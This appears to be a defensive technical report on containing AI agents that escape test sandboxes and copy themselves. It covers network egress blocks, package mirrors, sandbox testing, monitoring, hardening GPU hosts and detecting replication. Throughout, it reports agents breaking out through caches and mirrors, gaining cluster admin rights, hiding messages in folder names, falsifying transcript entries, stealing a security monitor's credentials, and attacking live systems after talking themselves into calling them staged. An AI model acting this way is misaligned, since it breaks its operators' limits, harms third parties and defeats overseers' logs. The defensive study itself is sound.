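The paper's remedy is better training. The team built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and trained the model on examples that avoided these traps. This may make such behaviour rarer, but it does not change the network.

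### Blocking outbound traffic by default

A default-deny rule would have stopped the ROME tunnel and all of the break-ins that Anthropic found, provided nobody had put the outside addresses on the allowlist. A firewall that filters only incoming traffic does not stop a reverse tunnel, because the connection starts from inside the network.

A default block on outbound traffic has to cover partners' machines too. Anthropic included one for its own clusters in the security effort it began in April 2026, but the July disclosures concerned machines that Irregular had set up. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox that, by default, has no internet access and connects only to the model itself. Tests that need the internet require a separate arrangement, in which Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they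 can reliably stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

OpenAI's incident supports the Toronto team's choice to enforce its rule outside the machines an agent might control. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. Ten days later, though, agents gained administrator rights over a whole research cluster, which gave them enough control to change the network boundary itself. They used those rights to create load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic among servers), and the load balancers may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

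OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. It has also added controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. A second layer adds little protection if the same administrator login can switch off both.

### Package mirrors and proxies

OpenAI's block on direct internet access worked, but agents still got out because their sandboxes could connect to a server that had internet access. Any service that an agent can reach and that has its own outside connection is a possible exit, including package mirrors, web caches, proxies and any tool that fetches a page on request.

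Agents can use a service to get out of a test environment without breaking into the service. Some of OpenAI's training tasks gave agents access to a central cache intended for reading web pages, but the cache also let them write to the web. In May, agents with that access found exposed Hugging Face logins and used them, through the cache, to create a repository. They then set up a small proxy on Hugging Face's servers and sent further requests through it.

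Patching alone could not make the mirror safe. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and within two days agents had found another way through. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say that, as they understand it, the software was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see which packages others had requested, and they could leave messages in folder names using only the permissions needed to install a package.

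A safer arrangement splits the mirror across two machines. One downloads and checks packages before the run, and the other, which has no outside connection, serves them to the sandboxes. An agent that takes over the second machine still has no way out. Giving each run its own copy of the store, and deleting it afterwards, would also stop agents from leaving material there for later runs. In OpenAI's case, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

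The drawback is that agents will sometimes need a package that nobody downloaded in advance. A missing file can make a task impossible, and in these incidents agents often looked for a way out of the test environment when they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that every task can be solved.

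OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Its new rules bar high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached web service for specific purposes. That service is now an obvious place for an agent to look for a way out, so it needs the closest monitoring.

### Testing the block from inside

Anthropic and Irregular both believed the test environment was offline, but a single connection attempt from inside it would have shown otherwise. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A check made only when someone builds the environment can be out of date by the next run.

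The tester should try to contact an outside server they control from inside the sandbox, using the agent's permissions. They should also check that server's log, because an error message in the sandbox does not prove that nothing got out. They then have to repeat the test through every service the agent may use.

| Test from inside the sandbox | Passing result | Incidents in which agents tried this |
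|---|---|---|
| Contact the tester's outside server | The server receives nothing | All three |
| Ask each permitted service to fetch a page from that server | The server receives nothing | OpenAI |
| Contact internal machines that the task does not need | No connection | OpenAI, ROME |
| Leave a note on a shared service and look for it from a second sandbox | The note is not visible | OpenAI |

A program can do these checks in minutes before each run. They find open connections and careless settings, but not unknown flaws. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror failed. The mirror would probably have passed a quick test that day, but agents got through it about 35 hours later.

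Anthropic asks evaluators to look for less obvious weaknesses by having the model itself examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. Humans supervise closely, and the model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Evaluators should run this test without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly.

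A few trial runs are unlikely to reveal a rare escape. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 attempts, 20 trials have only a 2% chance of showing it, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Watching the model is also a poor way to check whether a connection is open. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500, so an evaluator who only watched Claude's behaviour could easily have concluded that the environment was sealed. Testing the connection directly gives a result that does not depend on what the model does.

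### What the prompt can and cannot do

Telling Claude that it was offline probably made matters worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

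Anthropic now recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has misconfigured the network. It recommends avoiding claims about the environment because a misconfiguration can make them false. The prompt should also list which targets and actions are in scope.

Better prompts can make attacks much less common, but a network block also applies to agents that ignore their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt that its customers use. A hundredfold reduction among 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and some agents joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was out of scope.

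When a test deliberately allows internet access, containing the agent depends entirely on instructions and monitoring. In August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in one such test.

### Watching while the run goes on

OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the mirror as a message board and a stepping stone, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found the administrator-level break-in and repaired the mirror, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

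The lack of a rule for responding to alerts was therefore a bigger problem than a lack of alerts. Under a rule OpenAI has now set, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools that can halt every run of a given test at once, and a system that ends tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

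OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act, to this kind of test. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would do in the next incident, because OpenAI made them better at spotting this type of behaviour after studying what had happened. The page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

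Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of test transcripts after the runs. Its new classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during the run, blocks any it finds before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked over a weekend, changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Operators should not rely on transcripts as their only record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined had falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. These cases were small tests, but they are hard to reconcile fully with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. ROME's developers could trace their incident because the firewall kept its own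 records, which they could compare with the agent's. Operators should keep network logs on a system the agent can't obtain a login for, since on 19 July OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

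## How can machines with GPUs be made harder to take over?

An agent that escapes from its sandbox still needs a machine to run a copy of itself, and a GPU host is the best place. Such a host has the processors for a large model, often already has weights and an inference server installed, and usually has a fast connection because its owners move large files.

The Toronto worm's copies on machines without GPUs relied on GPU hosts for their reasoning and switched to another if one became overloaded or went offline. Securing a GPU host therefore deprives many infected machines of computing power, but it stops an outbreak only if the worm has no other GPU host to use. Guan and colleagues note that the GPUs they used belong to classes that have shipped in the millions.

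Many recent takeovers of AI servers required no sophisticated attack, because the owners had left services that accepted commands from anyone open to the internet. For most owners, closing off those services and requiring a login would protect their machines more than advanced measures such as confidential computing.

### How many machines are open to the internet

Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on an inference server. By default it answers only requests from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who finds an open server can use its models and make it download others. A replicating agent that uses such a server can skip three of the six steps: obtaining the weights, moving them and starting an inference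 server. It only has to start a harness somewhere and send its requests to the open server.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest survey, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the survey found 175,108 different open Ollama hosts in 130 countries, though far fewer were open at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for three quarters of the sightings. In a scan on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. The two surveys used different methods, so the lower number doesn't show that owners have closed the rest.

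Censys found exposed AI software at 267,915 internet addresses in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*. However, about 43% of those ran n8n, a workflow automation program that doesn't need a GPU. A separate scan by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a web login, according to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder attributes the missing logins to the software itself, because many AI projects leave authentication off by default.

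None of these surveys counted GPU hosts directly. Ollama also runs on ordinary processors, and the most common models in SentinelOne's survey had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which take up about 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits each. Many of the machines probably couldn't run Qwen3.6-27B, and the number that could is unknown.

Strangers have already used many of the open servers. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 open servers (54.8%). On 1,817 of them, the model list included at least one model that the server had fetched from a bare internet address. Whoever controls that address can learn from the download that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside. Some traces from June were still there in November, so the owners of those servers had apparently not checked their model lists for months.

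Attackers find new servers quickly. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a criminal operation that looked up exposed AI servers in public scan results and resold access to AI models at a discount of 40–60%. Attempts to exploit a server began within hours of it appearing in those results. Even a server opened only for an afternoon's test may therefore be attacked the same day.

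By mid-2026, attackers were also running hacking agents on other people's models. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated attack tool that used an open Ollama server as its reasoning engine for about eight and a half hours on 12 June. The tool attacked only private practice targets, and its purpose remains unclear. Between March and May, Zenity Labs caught three more operators using exposed model servers to power offensive tools. Clark notes that the owner of such a server would see heavier processor use and an open port, but no sign of the attack the model was directing.

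*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports the case closest to a self-replicating system. Symantec's honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, received the complete instructions for an agent that attackers ran on hijacked models. The attackers told the agent to search for new targets, break in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot did not carry out the instructions, so the case shows what the attackers wanted but not how well the agent worked. The agent was also meant to spread miners, not copies of a model.

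### ShadowRay

The ShadowRay campaigns provide better evidence about real GPU clusters than the Palisade and Toronto experiments, in which researchers deliberately made the targets weak. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines by running whatever code its users submit. Its developers intended it for closed networks, but many users left it open to the internet without a login. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal data. The developers considered the open job service a feature, so they did not patch it.

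*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo discovered in November 2025. The attackers submitted a job to an open cluster and used Ray's scheduler to start their software on every machine in it. They also used captured clusters to search the internet for more clusters. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers, some of them honeypots, were visible online, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

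Oligo found that, besides computing power, the attackers had gained access to database passwords and cloud credentials on captured machines, and on some of them to the weights of companies' own models. One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and data sets. Lumelsky and Elbaz point out that the attackers could have stolen the models, but do not report any theft.

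This campaign spread a cryptocurrency miner, which is far smaller than an AI model. But a replicating AI system with the same access could have used Ray to start an inference server, and some machines already had model weights on them. The attackers also hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the dashboard showed 0% utilisation.

Ray's developers have since added a login in version 2.52.0, but it is off by default, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*. The same version, released in November 2025, fixed a separate flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's computer through Ray, even if Ray accepted only local connections. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of actively exploited ones on 17 August 2026,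 almost nine months after the patch came out, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

### What each layer of protection blocks

No single measure covers every way into a GPU host, so an owner needs several.

| Layer | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No management ports on the internet | Strangers who find the machine by scanning | An agent already inside the network |
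| A login on every inference server and job scheduler | Anyone without the credential | An agent that steals the credential |
| No stored credentials | Logging in to other machines from a captured one | Attacks on flaws in those machines |
| Segmentation | Access to most of the network | Attacks within the same segment |
| Default-deny egress | Downloads of weights and tools | Use of weights already on the machine |
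| Fast patching | Attacks on known flaws | Unknown flaws and careless settings |
| Only signed software and approved models | An unapproved inference server | Misuse of an approved one |
| Isolation between tenants | One customer's program reaching another's data | Flaws in the isolation software |
| Attestation at start-up | Altered software when the machine starts | Break-ins after it has started |

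#### Ports and logins

Owners can open a port without noticing. Cornelißen notes that the usual instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a popular container program, make the server reachable from other machines. Docker also routes the traffic past a common Linux firewall, so a rule that appears to block the port has no effect. The owner should therefore test the port by trying to connect from a different network. Ollama has no login for its local service, so anyone who needs remote access has to put a proxy with a login in front of it or use a private network.

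A login protects a cluster only if the owner keeps its credential secret. Ray's new login uses one fixed token for the whole cluster. An agent that reads the token on one machine can submit jobs to all the others, so the token should not be in a file or setting that ordinary jobs can read.

#### Credentials and segmentation

Credentials tend to accumulate on GPU hosts because jobs there fetch data from many places. Rapid7 found signs on 55 of the servers it scanned that someone had tried to read files such as password lists and cloud settings, but it could not tell whether any attempt had succeeded. The ShadowRay attackers did get credentials, including a database password from the settings of a running job. Each job should receive only a short-lived credential for the data it needs, as with the agent permissions described earlier.

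Segmentation matters most for systems like Ray, which trust their own network. Saglam warns that every machine inside Ray's boundary is in effect authorised to submit work to the cluster. If the boundary covers the whole office network, an agent that takes over a receptionist's computer could start programs on the GPUs. A sensible design puts the cluster in its own segment, accepts jobs only from a few named machines, and keeps the storage for model weights in another segment. Guan and colleagues also recommend wider use of network isolation to slow AI-driven worms, although they didn't test how much it would help.

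#### Outbound traffic

A firewall that blocked outbound connections by default would have disrupted the second ShadowRay campaign after the break-in. Captured machines fetched the attackers' latest software every 15 minutes from GitLab, a public code-hosting site, and the miners needed an outside connection to earn money. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. After GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours. Owners whose firewalls already blocked both sites would not have had to wait for either company to act.

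The rule has to cover traffic inside the network too, because a replica on a neighbouring machine can supply the weights without any internet connection. When a target had no internet access, the Toronto harness recorded this so that the agent would stop trying methods that relied on downloads. GPU hosts that don't work together have little reason to exchange large files, so the owner can usually block connections between them.

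#### Patching

Many owners patch far too slowly to keep up with a worm like the Toronto one. Censys tracked four widely used business programs and found that owners of exposed Jenkins servers, which build and test software, upgraded 5–9% of them a month. At that rate, half the servers would be upgraded in about 7 to 14 months. For the file-transfer program Cleo, the usual rate was 1.9% a month, so upgrading half would take about three years. Owners of Cleo servers upgraded much faster after a ransomware gang claimed attacks through two critical flaws, and 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had a newer version by January 2025.

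These programs don't run on GPUs, and a well-staffed AI laboratory should do better than the average owner of an exposed server. But the oldest versions hardly declined, probably because nobody looks after the servers running them. Switching off an abandoned GPU server is safer than leaving it on a patching schedule that nobody follows.

#### Approved software and models

If a machine runs only signed programs, an agent cannot simply install its own inference server. This works well on a production server with a fixed job, but much less well on a research machine, where people run new code all day. The coding agent's test jobs raise the same problem.

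The owner can also restrict which models the inference server loads, but a model's name is not enough to identify it. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers with models called gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus, but those are names of closed models that nobody can download, so the files were probably small open-weight models under false names. A cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, is much more reliable than a name. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends monitoring the versions of deployed weights, which helps to reveal altered files. A separate system should compare the fingerprints, so that an agent on the machine cannot interfere with the check.

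#### Isolation between tenants

Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on the same GPU host in separate containers. Many of these services use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that allowed a malicious container to take full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and describes it as a systemic risk to AI services. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that a successful attack could give an intruder higher privileges, disclose information and alter data.

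On a shared machine, an agent that exploited a flaw like this could reach other customers' models. NVIDIA fixed this one, but researchers found another in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists a flaw in toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 that might also let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so the remedy is to install version 1.19.1.

Two such flaws in about a year are a good reason not to rely on containers alone for an untrusted agent. A container shares the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, so an agent in a virtual machine has another barrier to break through. A provider can go further and give each customer a whole physical machine. That costs more because some GPUs will sit idle, but it seems justified for agents being tested for hacking ability.

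### Confidential computing and attestation

Ordinary encryption leaves a model's weights exposed in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the machine's operator out of that memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor encrypts the memory with a key the operator cannot read.

NVIDIA's H100 extended this protection to GPUs. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so someone monitoring the connection can't read the data. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, but the hardware blocks attempts to read it from outside. Together these measures shut out the cloud provider's administrators, other customers on the machine, and an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system.

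The slowdown is modest for large models. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests and almost none for larger models with long inputs. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, whereas a large model spends most of its time calculating inside the GPU. Work that constantly moves data in and out slows down more.

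Before the owner of the weights sends them to such a machine, it needs evidence that the protection is switched on. Attestation provides this in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates fingerprints of the firmware and software it loads.
2. It signs them with a secret key built into the chip.
3. A server that the owner controls checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
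4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Guan and colleagues used a related check to contain their worm. A cryptographic attestation service kept it from starting by accident on a machine outside the test network.

None of this stops an agent that is authorised to use the machine. Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from everyone outside it, but the agent's programs run inside, where the weights are readable. If the agent has permission to open the weights file or start programs there, the hardware carries out its commands like any other user's. Attestation doesn't help much either, because it describes the software at start-up, and the machine still has a valid certificate if an agent breaks into the inference server an hour later.

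Confidential computing can also make a defender's work harder. If a replica rents a confidential machine from a cloud provider, the provider cannot inspect the machine's memory to see which model is running. The provider can still see the network traffic and the bill, and can switch the machine off. Providers that offer confidential GPUs therefore need good identity checks and traffic monitoring.

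### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025, university researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing hardware of Intel and AMD. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered secret keys the hardware uses for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look genuine. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends partly on the main processor.

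The chip makers acknowledged the results but broadly replied that their products are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a company that trusts its data centre, but much less reassuring for a developer that sends weights to customers' machines, because the hardware is then supposed to protect the weights from the customers, who have physical access to it.

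TEE.fail doesn't directly help an AI agent that breaks in over the internet, because the agent cannot attach a device to a memory chip. The bigger worry is that someone could extract the key on one machine and use it elsewhere to obtain weights for an ordinary server that falsely claims to be confidential. Developers can limit this risk by releasing weights only to machines they have registered in advance, in buildings with guards and locked racks.

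### Machines that nobody hardens

All of these measures require an owner who applies them, and many exposed machines don't seem to have one. Between a third and just over half of the Ollama hosts in SentinelOne's survey, depending on how hosts are classified, were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes. The network type was unknown for almost a fifth of all hosts. A cloud provider can disconnect a customer's machine, but SentinelOne points out that security teams often can't do the same to a computer in someone's house.

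Many of these machines are weak, and Anthropic's tests suggested that a household device such as a TV box is too slow to be much use for running a model. But a gaming computer with a 24 GB GPU can run the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, and its owner is unlikely to know about segmentation or attestation. Model makers also keep improving small models, so the hardware that a capable agent needs is becoming more common.

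Hardening therefore does more for the individual owner than for the internet as a whole. If owners closed nine in ten of SentinelOne's 23,000 persistent hosts, about 2,300 would remain open, and public scan results would still help an agent find them. Safer defaults would reach more owners than advice does. Ray's developers say they are working towards turning on the login by default, which would protect new users who never read the security instructions, but not old installations that nobody updates.

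## How can defenders recognise an AI system that is copying itself?

Antivirus software has traditionally recognised malware by its code. Analysts pick out a distinctive piece of a known worm, called a signature, and the software blocks any file that contains it. An AI agent that copies itself may have no such signature. In the Palisade experiments, agents moved the weights with standard copying tools and ran them with vLLM, which many companies use for legitimate work. The Toronto worm worked out a new attack for each machine, so a signature from one attack would not reliably match the next.

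Defenders have to look for a sequence of events. In a typical replication, one machine scans the network and logs in to another it has never contacted, and a very large transfer follows. The second machine then starts an inference server, its GPU load rises, and it begins scanning too. Each of these events is common where people work with AI models, but the whole sequence is rare, especially when a second machine repeats it.

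### What earlier worm detectors achieved

Detecting worms by their behaviour is an old idea. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an ordinary computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting the rate of connections to new machines.

Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* describes a Linux program that limited how quickly a computer could connect to new machines. The computer could connect freely to the last five machines it had contacted, but to only one other machine per second. Further attempts waited in a queue, and once 100 were waiting, the program blocked all new connections. It stopped a real worm, Nimda, in under a second. False alarms did little harm because they usually delayed legitimate connections only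 slightly.

An AI agent could stay within that limit and still spread. One new machine per second allows 86,400 a day, and each copy in Palisade's four-machine chain took about 54 minutes. The throttle would stop only an agent that scanned a large network at full speed.

A team at the American research organisation MITRE (Ellis, Aiken and colleagues, 2006) looked at the shape of the spread as well as its speed. *Graph-based Worm Detection On Operational Enterprise Networks* describes a program that draws a line between two machines whenever one contacts the other in a particular way, then follows the lines outward. A worm produces a growing tree because each infected machine infects others. In normal office traffic, the number of machines tends to shrink with each step outward.

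Ellis and colleagues tested the program on about a year of traffic from a building with roughly 400 staff. It raised 3.1 false alarms a day, or 1.6 after they exempted three central servers and the company's own security scanner. Williamson's published thresholds gave far too many false alarms on the same network. The team also calculated that a worm like Zotob, which spread in 2005, would have set off an alarm after about two seconds, when it had infected only one or two of 600 vulnerable machines. No worm appeared during the year, so they could not test this estimate on a real one.

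That program would probably have missed Palisade's chain. It kept only five minutes of traffic in memory, so it would have discarded its record of each copy long before the next one. It also relied on a worm using the same method of attack repeatedly, whereas each copy in the chain broke in through a different flaw. A defender can avoid both problems by building the tree from large transfers instead of attacks. Large transfers are rare enough that records of them can be kept for weeks, and every copy in the chain involved one, regardless of how the agent had broken in.

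Another sign is a server that starts acting as a client, making requests where it used to answer them. Ellis noted that worms cause this change in *A Behavioral Approach to Worm Detection*. The sign suits GPU hosts well because an inference server normally waits for requests. If one starts opening login sessions on other machines, defenders should find out why.

### The signs and where to find them

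Air and colleagues name four observable signs of replication: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new vLLM processes and network scanning. The table adds two more signs, the login and the repetition, and lists the innocent explanations an investigator has to rule out.

| Sign | Where it shows up | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Firewall and network logs | The company's own security scanner |
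| First login between two machines | Login records | A new employee or a new job |
| Very large transfer | Network traffic counts | A backup or a planned model deployment |
| New inference server | List of running programs | A researcher trying out a model |
| GPU load | Job scheduler; power use | A training run |
| Same sequence from the new machine | All of the above, matched by time | Software that distributes files from machine to machine |

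The last sign, a machine that receives the model file and soon sends it elsewhere, is the most informative. When engineers install a model on many machines, they usually copy it from a central store, so the receiving machines don't send it on. But this sign appears only when the first copy is already working on a second, so a defender who waits for it has at least one replica to remove.

Different teams often hold these records. The network team may see the transfer, the identity team may see the login, and the research group may see the GPU load, but no team has enough evidence on its own to raise an alarm. The company needs one system that collects all three records and matches them by machine and time.

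### Is a 100 GB transfer easy to notice?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the size of the models would make an agent noticeable. He told The Guardian, as quoted by Futurism, that sending 100 GB through a company network after every break-in would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He expected the Palisade agents to do much worse in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

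Air and colleagues accept that detection is possible in principle but give four reasons why it is difficult:

- Their agents moved the weights in several ways, including three copying tools and downloads from Hugging Face.
- Each replica had different file locations, start-up scripts and settings.
- Large model transfers and new inference servers are routine wherever people do machine learning.
- A new copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, which is faster than most security teams respond.

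The first two reasons are mainly problems for detectors that look for a particular program or file name. A network counter registers 119 GB whichever tool sends it, and a model takes up GPU memory wherever its files are. Legitimate model traffic is a much bigger problem. O'Reilly is probably right about an accounting firm, where nobody has a reason to send 100 GB to a machine for the first time, but people at an AI company do this routinely.

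His figure is also too high for the smaller models. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is about 22 GB, and many companies would mistake a transfer of that size for a backup or a batch of video files. An agent could also send the file in pieces over several days, so the detector should add up the traffic between each pair of machines over a week or more.

### How a second sign reduces false alarms

Suppose an AI company's network carries 20,000 large transfers a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 20 false alarms a day, about ten times as many as the MITRE team was willing to accept. Now suppose the company raises an alarm only if there is also a second sign, such as a first login between the two machines within the previous hour. If 1% of the false alarms have that sign, only 0.2 a day remain, or one every five days.

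Requiring the second sign also makes the detector miss more real cases. For example, if the transfer rule alone catches 90% of real replications, and the unusual login is present in 80% of those, the combined rule catches 72%.

| | Large transfer only | Large transfer and unusual login |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 20 | 0.2 |
| False alarms per year | 7,300 | 73 |
| Real replications caught | 90% | 72% |
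| Real replications missed | 10% | 28% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the second sign is usually worth requiring despite its drawbacks. If the company faces one real attempt a year, about one alarm in 8,000 is real under the first rule, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Under the combined rule, about one in 100 is real, and there are few enough alarms for staff to investigate each one properly.

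The company can page someone immediately when both signs are present and have an analyst review the single-sign alarms daily. Reviewing 20 alarms at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours. This catches some of the cases that the two-sign rule misses, though perhaps too late to stop the first copies.

The calculation depends heavily on the choice of second sign, which should be common in replication and rare in ordinary deployments. A new inference server often follows a legitimate transfer too, because people move models in order to run them. If five of the 20 daily false alarms came from researchers installing a model, this sign would leave five false alarms a day instead of one every five days.

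### Telling a replica from a deployment

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found that behaviour alone is a poor way to detect AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval, a milder problem than replication. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. In their tests, two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged every twin.

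Canale and Soulis's own detector also checked which service a program was contacting, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It flagged none of the twins and detected each of the 12 test agents in at least three of five runs. They ran the test on a single workstation and consider it too small to rank detectors.

The detector's main weakness was that it scans only once an hour. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three. If the scans are independent, three in a row would miss such an agent about 30% of the time. Palisade's copies took less than an hour each, so a replica could finish its own first copy before the second scan. Recording programs as they start would avoid this gap, but it produces far more data.

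Self-replication looks much like an ordinary model deployment. An engineer who sets up a new inference server copies a large file, starts vLLM and fills the GPU's memory, just as a replicating agent does. The two are even harder to tell apart when the agent's job is to run such servers. Liu and colleagues tested agents that had to balance the load on an inference service, and in a newer scenario an automated process periodically shut services down to free resources. An agent that starts another copy in such a setting may only be carrying out its assigned task.

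Defenders can distinguish an AI system's copy of itself from a legitimate deployment by checking whether anyone approved the new server. A company can keep a register of planned deployments that lists the machine, the model file's fingerprint and the person responsible, and then investigate every inference server that isn't on it. The register works only if researchers use it, which is easier to enforce in a production cluster than in a university group. An agent must not have permission to add entries, or it could approve its own copies.

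None of these detection tests involved an AI system copying itself. The MITRE team used a year of real traffic, with no worm in it. The Palisade and Toronto teams ran replicating agents, but without ordinary company traffic for them to hide among. Researchers could run a replication in a sealed network while replaying recorded traffic from a real GPU cluster. They would need many trials, because a detector that caught 20 replications out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

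### Copies that send no weights out

An agent can also copy itself without sending its weights anywhere. Each method leaves a different sign, and someone other than the first machine's owner may be best placed to see it.

| Method | What moves | Best sign | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a public model | Weights, from a public site to the new machine | An unexpected large download | Owner of the new machine |
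| Copying only the harness, with a stolen API key | A small amount of code | Unusual use of the key | The model's provider; the key's owner |
| Starting an unsanctioned copy in the same data centre | Nothing leaves the data centre | GPU time that belongs to no approved job | Operator of the data centre |

#### Downloading a public model

Palisade saw such downloads most often with Opus 4.6. In these cases, the first machine sends little more than commands, so an alarm on its outbound traffic won't go off. But the new machine receives tens of gigabytes, which its owner's firewall can count even if the connection is encrypted.

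An alarm on inbound traffic volume works best if researchers get their models from an internal store, because any large download from an outside site is then unexpected. The store needs its own log, since an agent might fetch the model from there. On a machine where people try out new public models every day, the alarm would need to be combined with a second sign of self-copying.

#### Copying the harness with a stolen key

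If an agent runs on a closed model, it can copy its harness to another machine and use a stolen API key to send requests to the same model. This creates a second agent but not a second copy of the weights. The harness is small enough to pass for an ordinary software update. But the provider sees the key in use from an unfamiliar address, or from two places at once, and the key's owner sees a higher bill.

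*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes traffic to AI providers as the most reliable structural point for detecting systems outside human control, because the strongest models run at a few cloud companies. It rates monitoring this traffic as high in value and medium in feasibility, and suggests billing anomalies as further evidence. Its list of 12 observable signs draws on earlier research and interviews with 14 experts, but the researchers have not tested it against real incidents.

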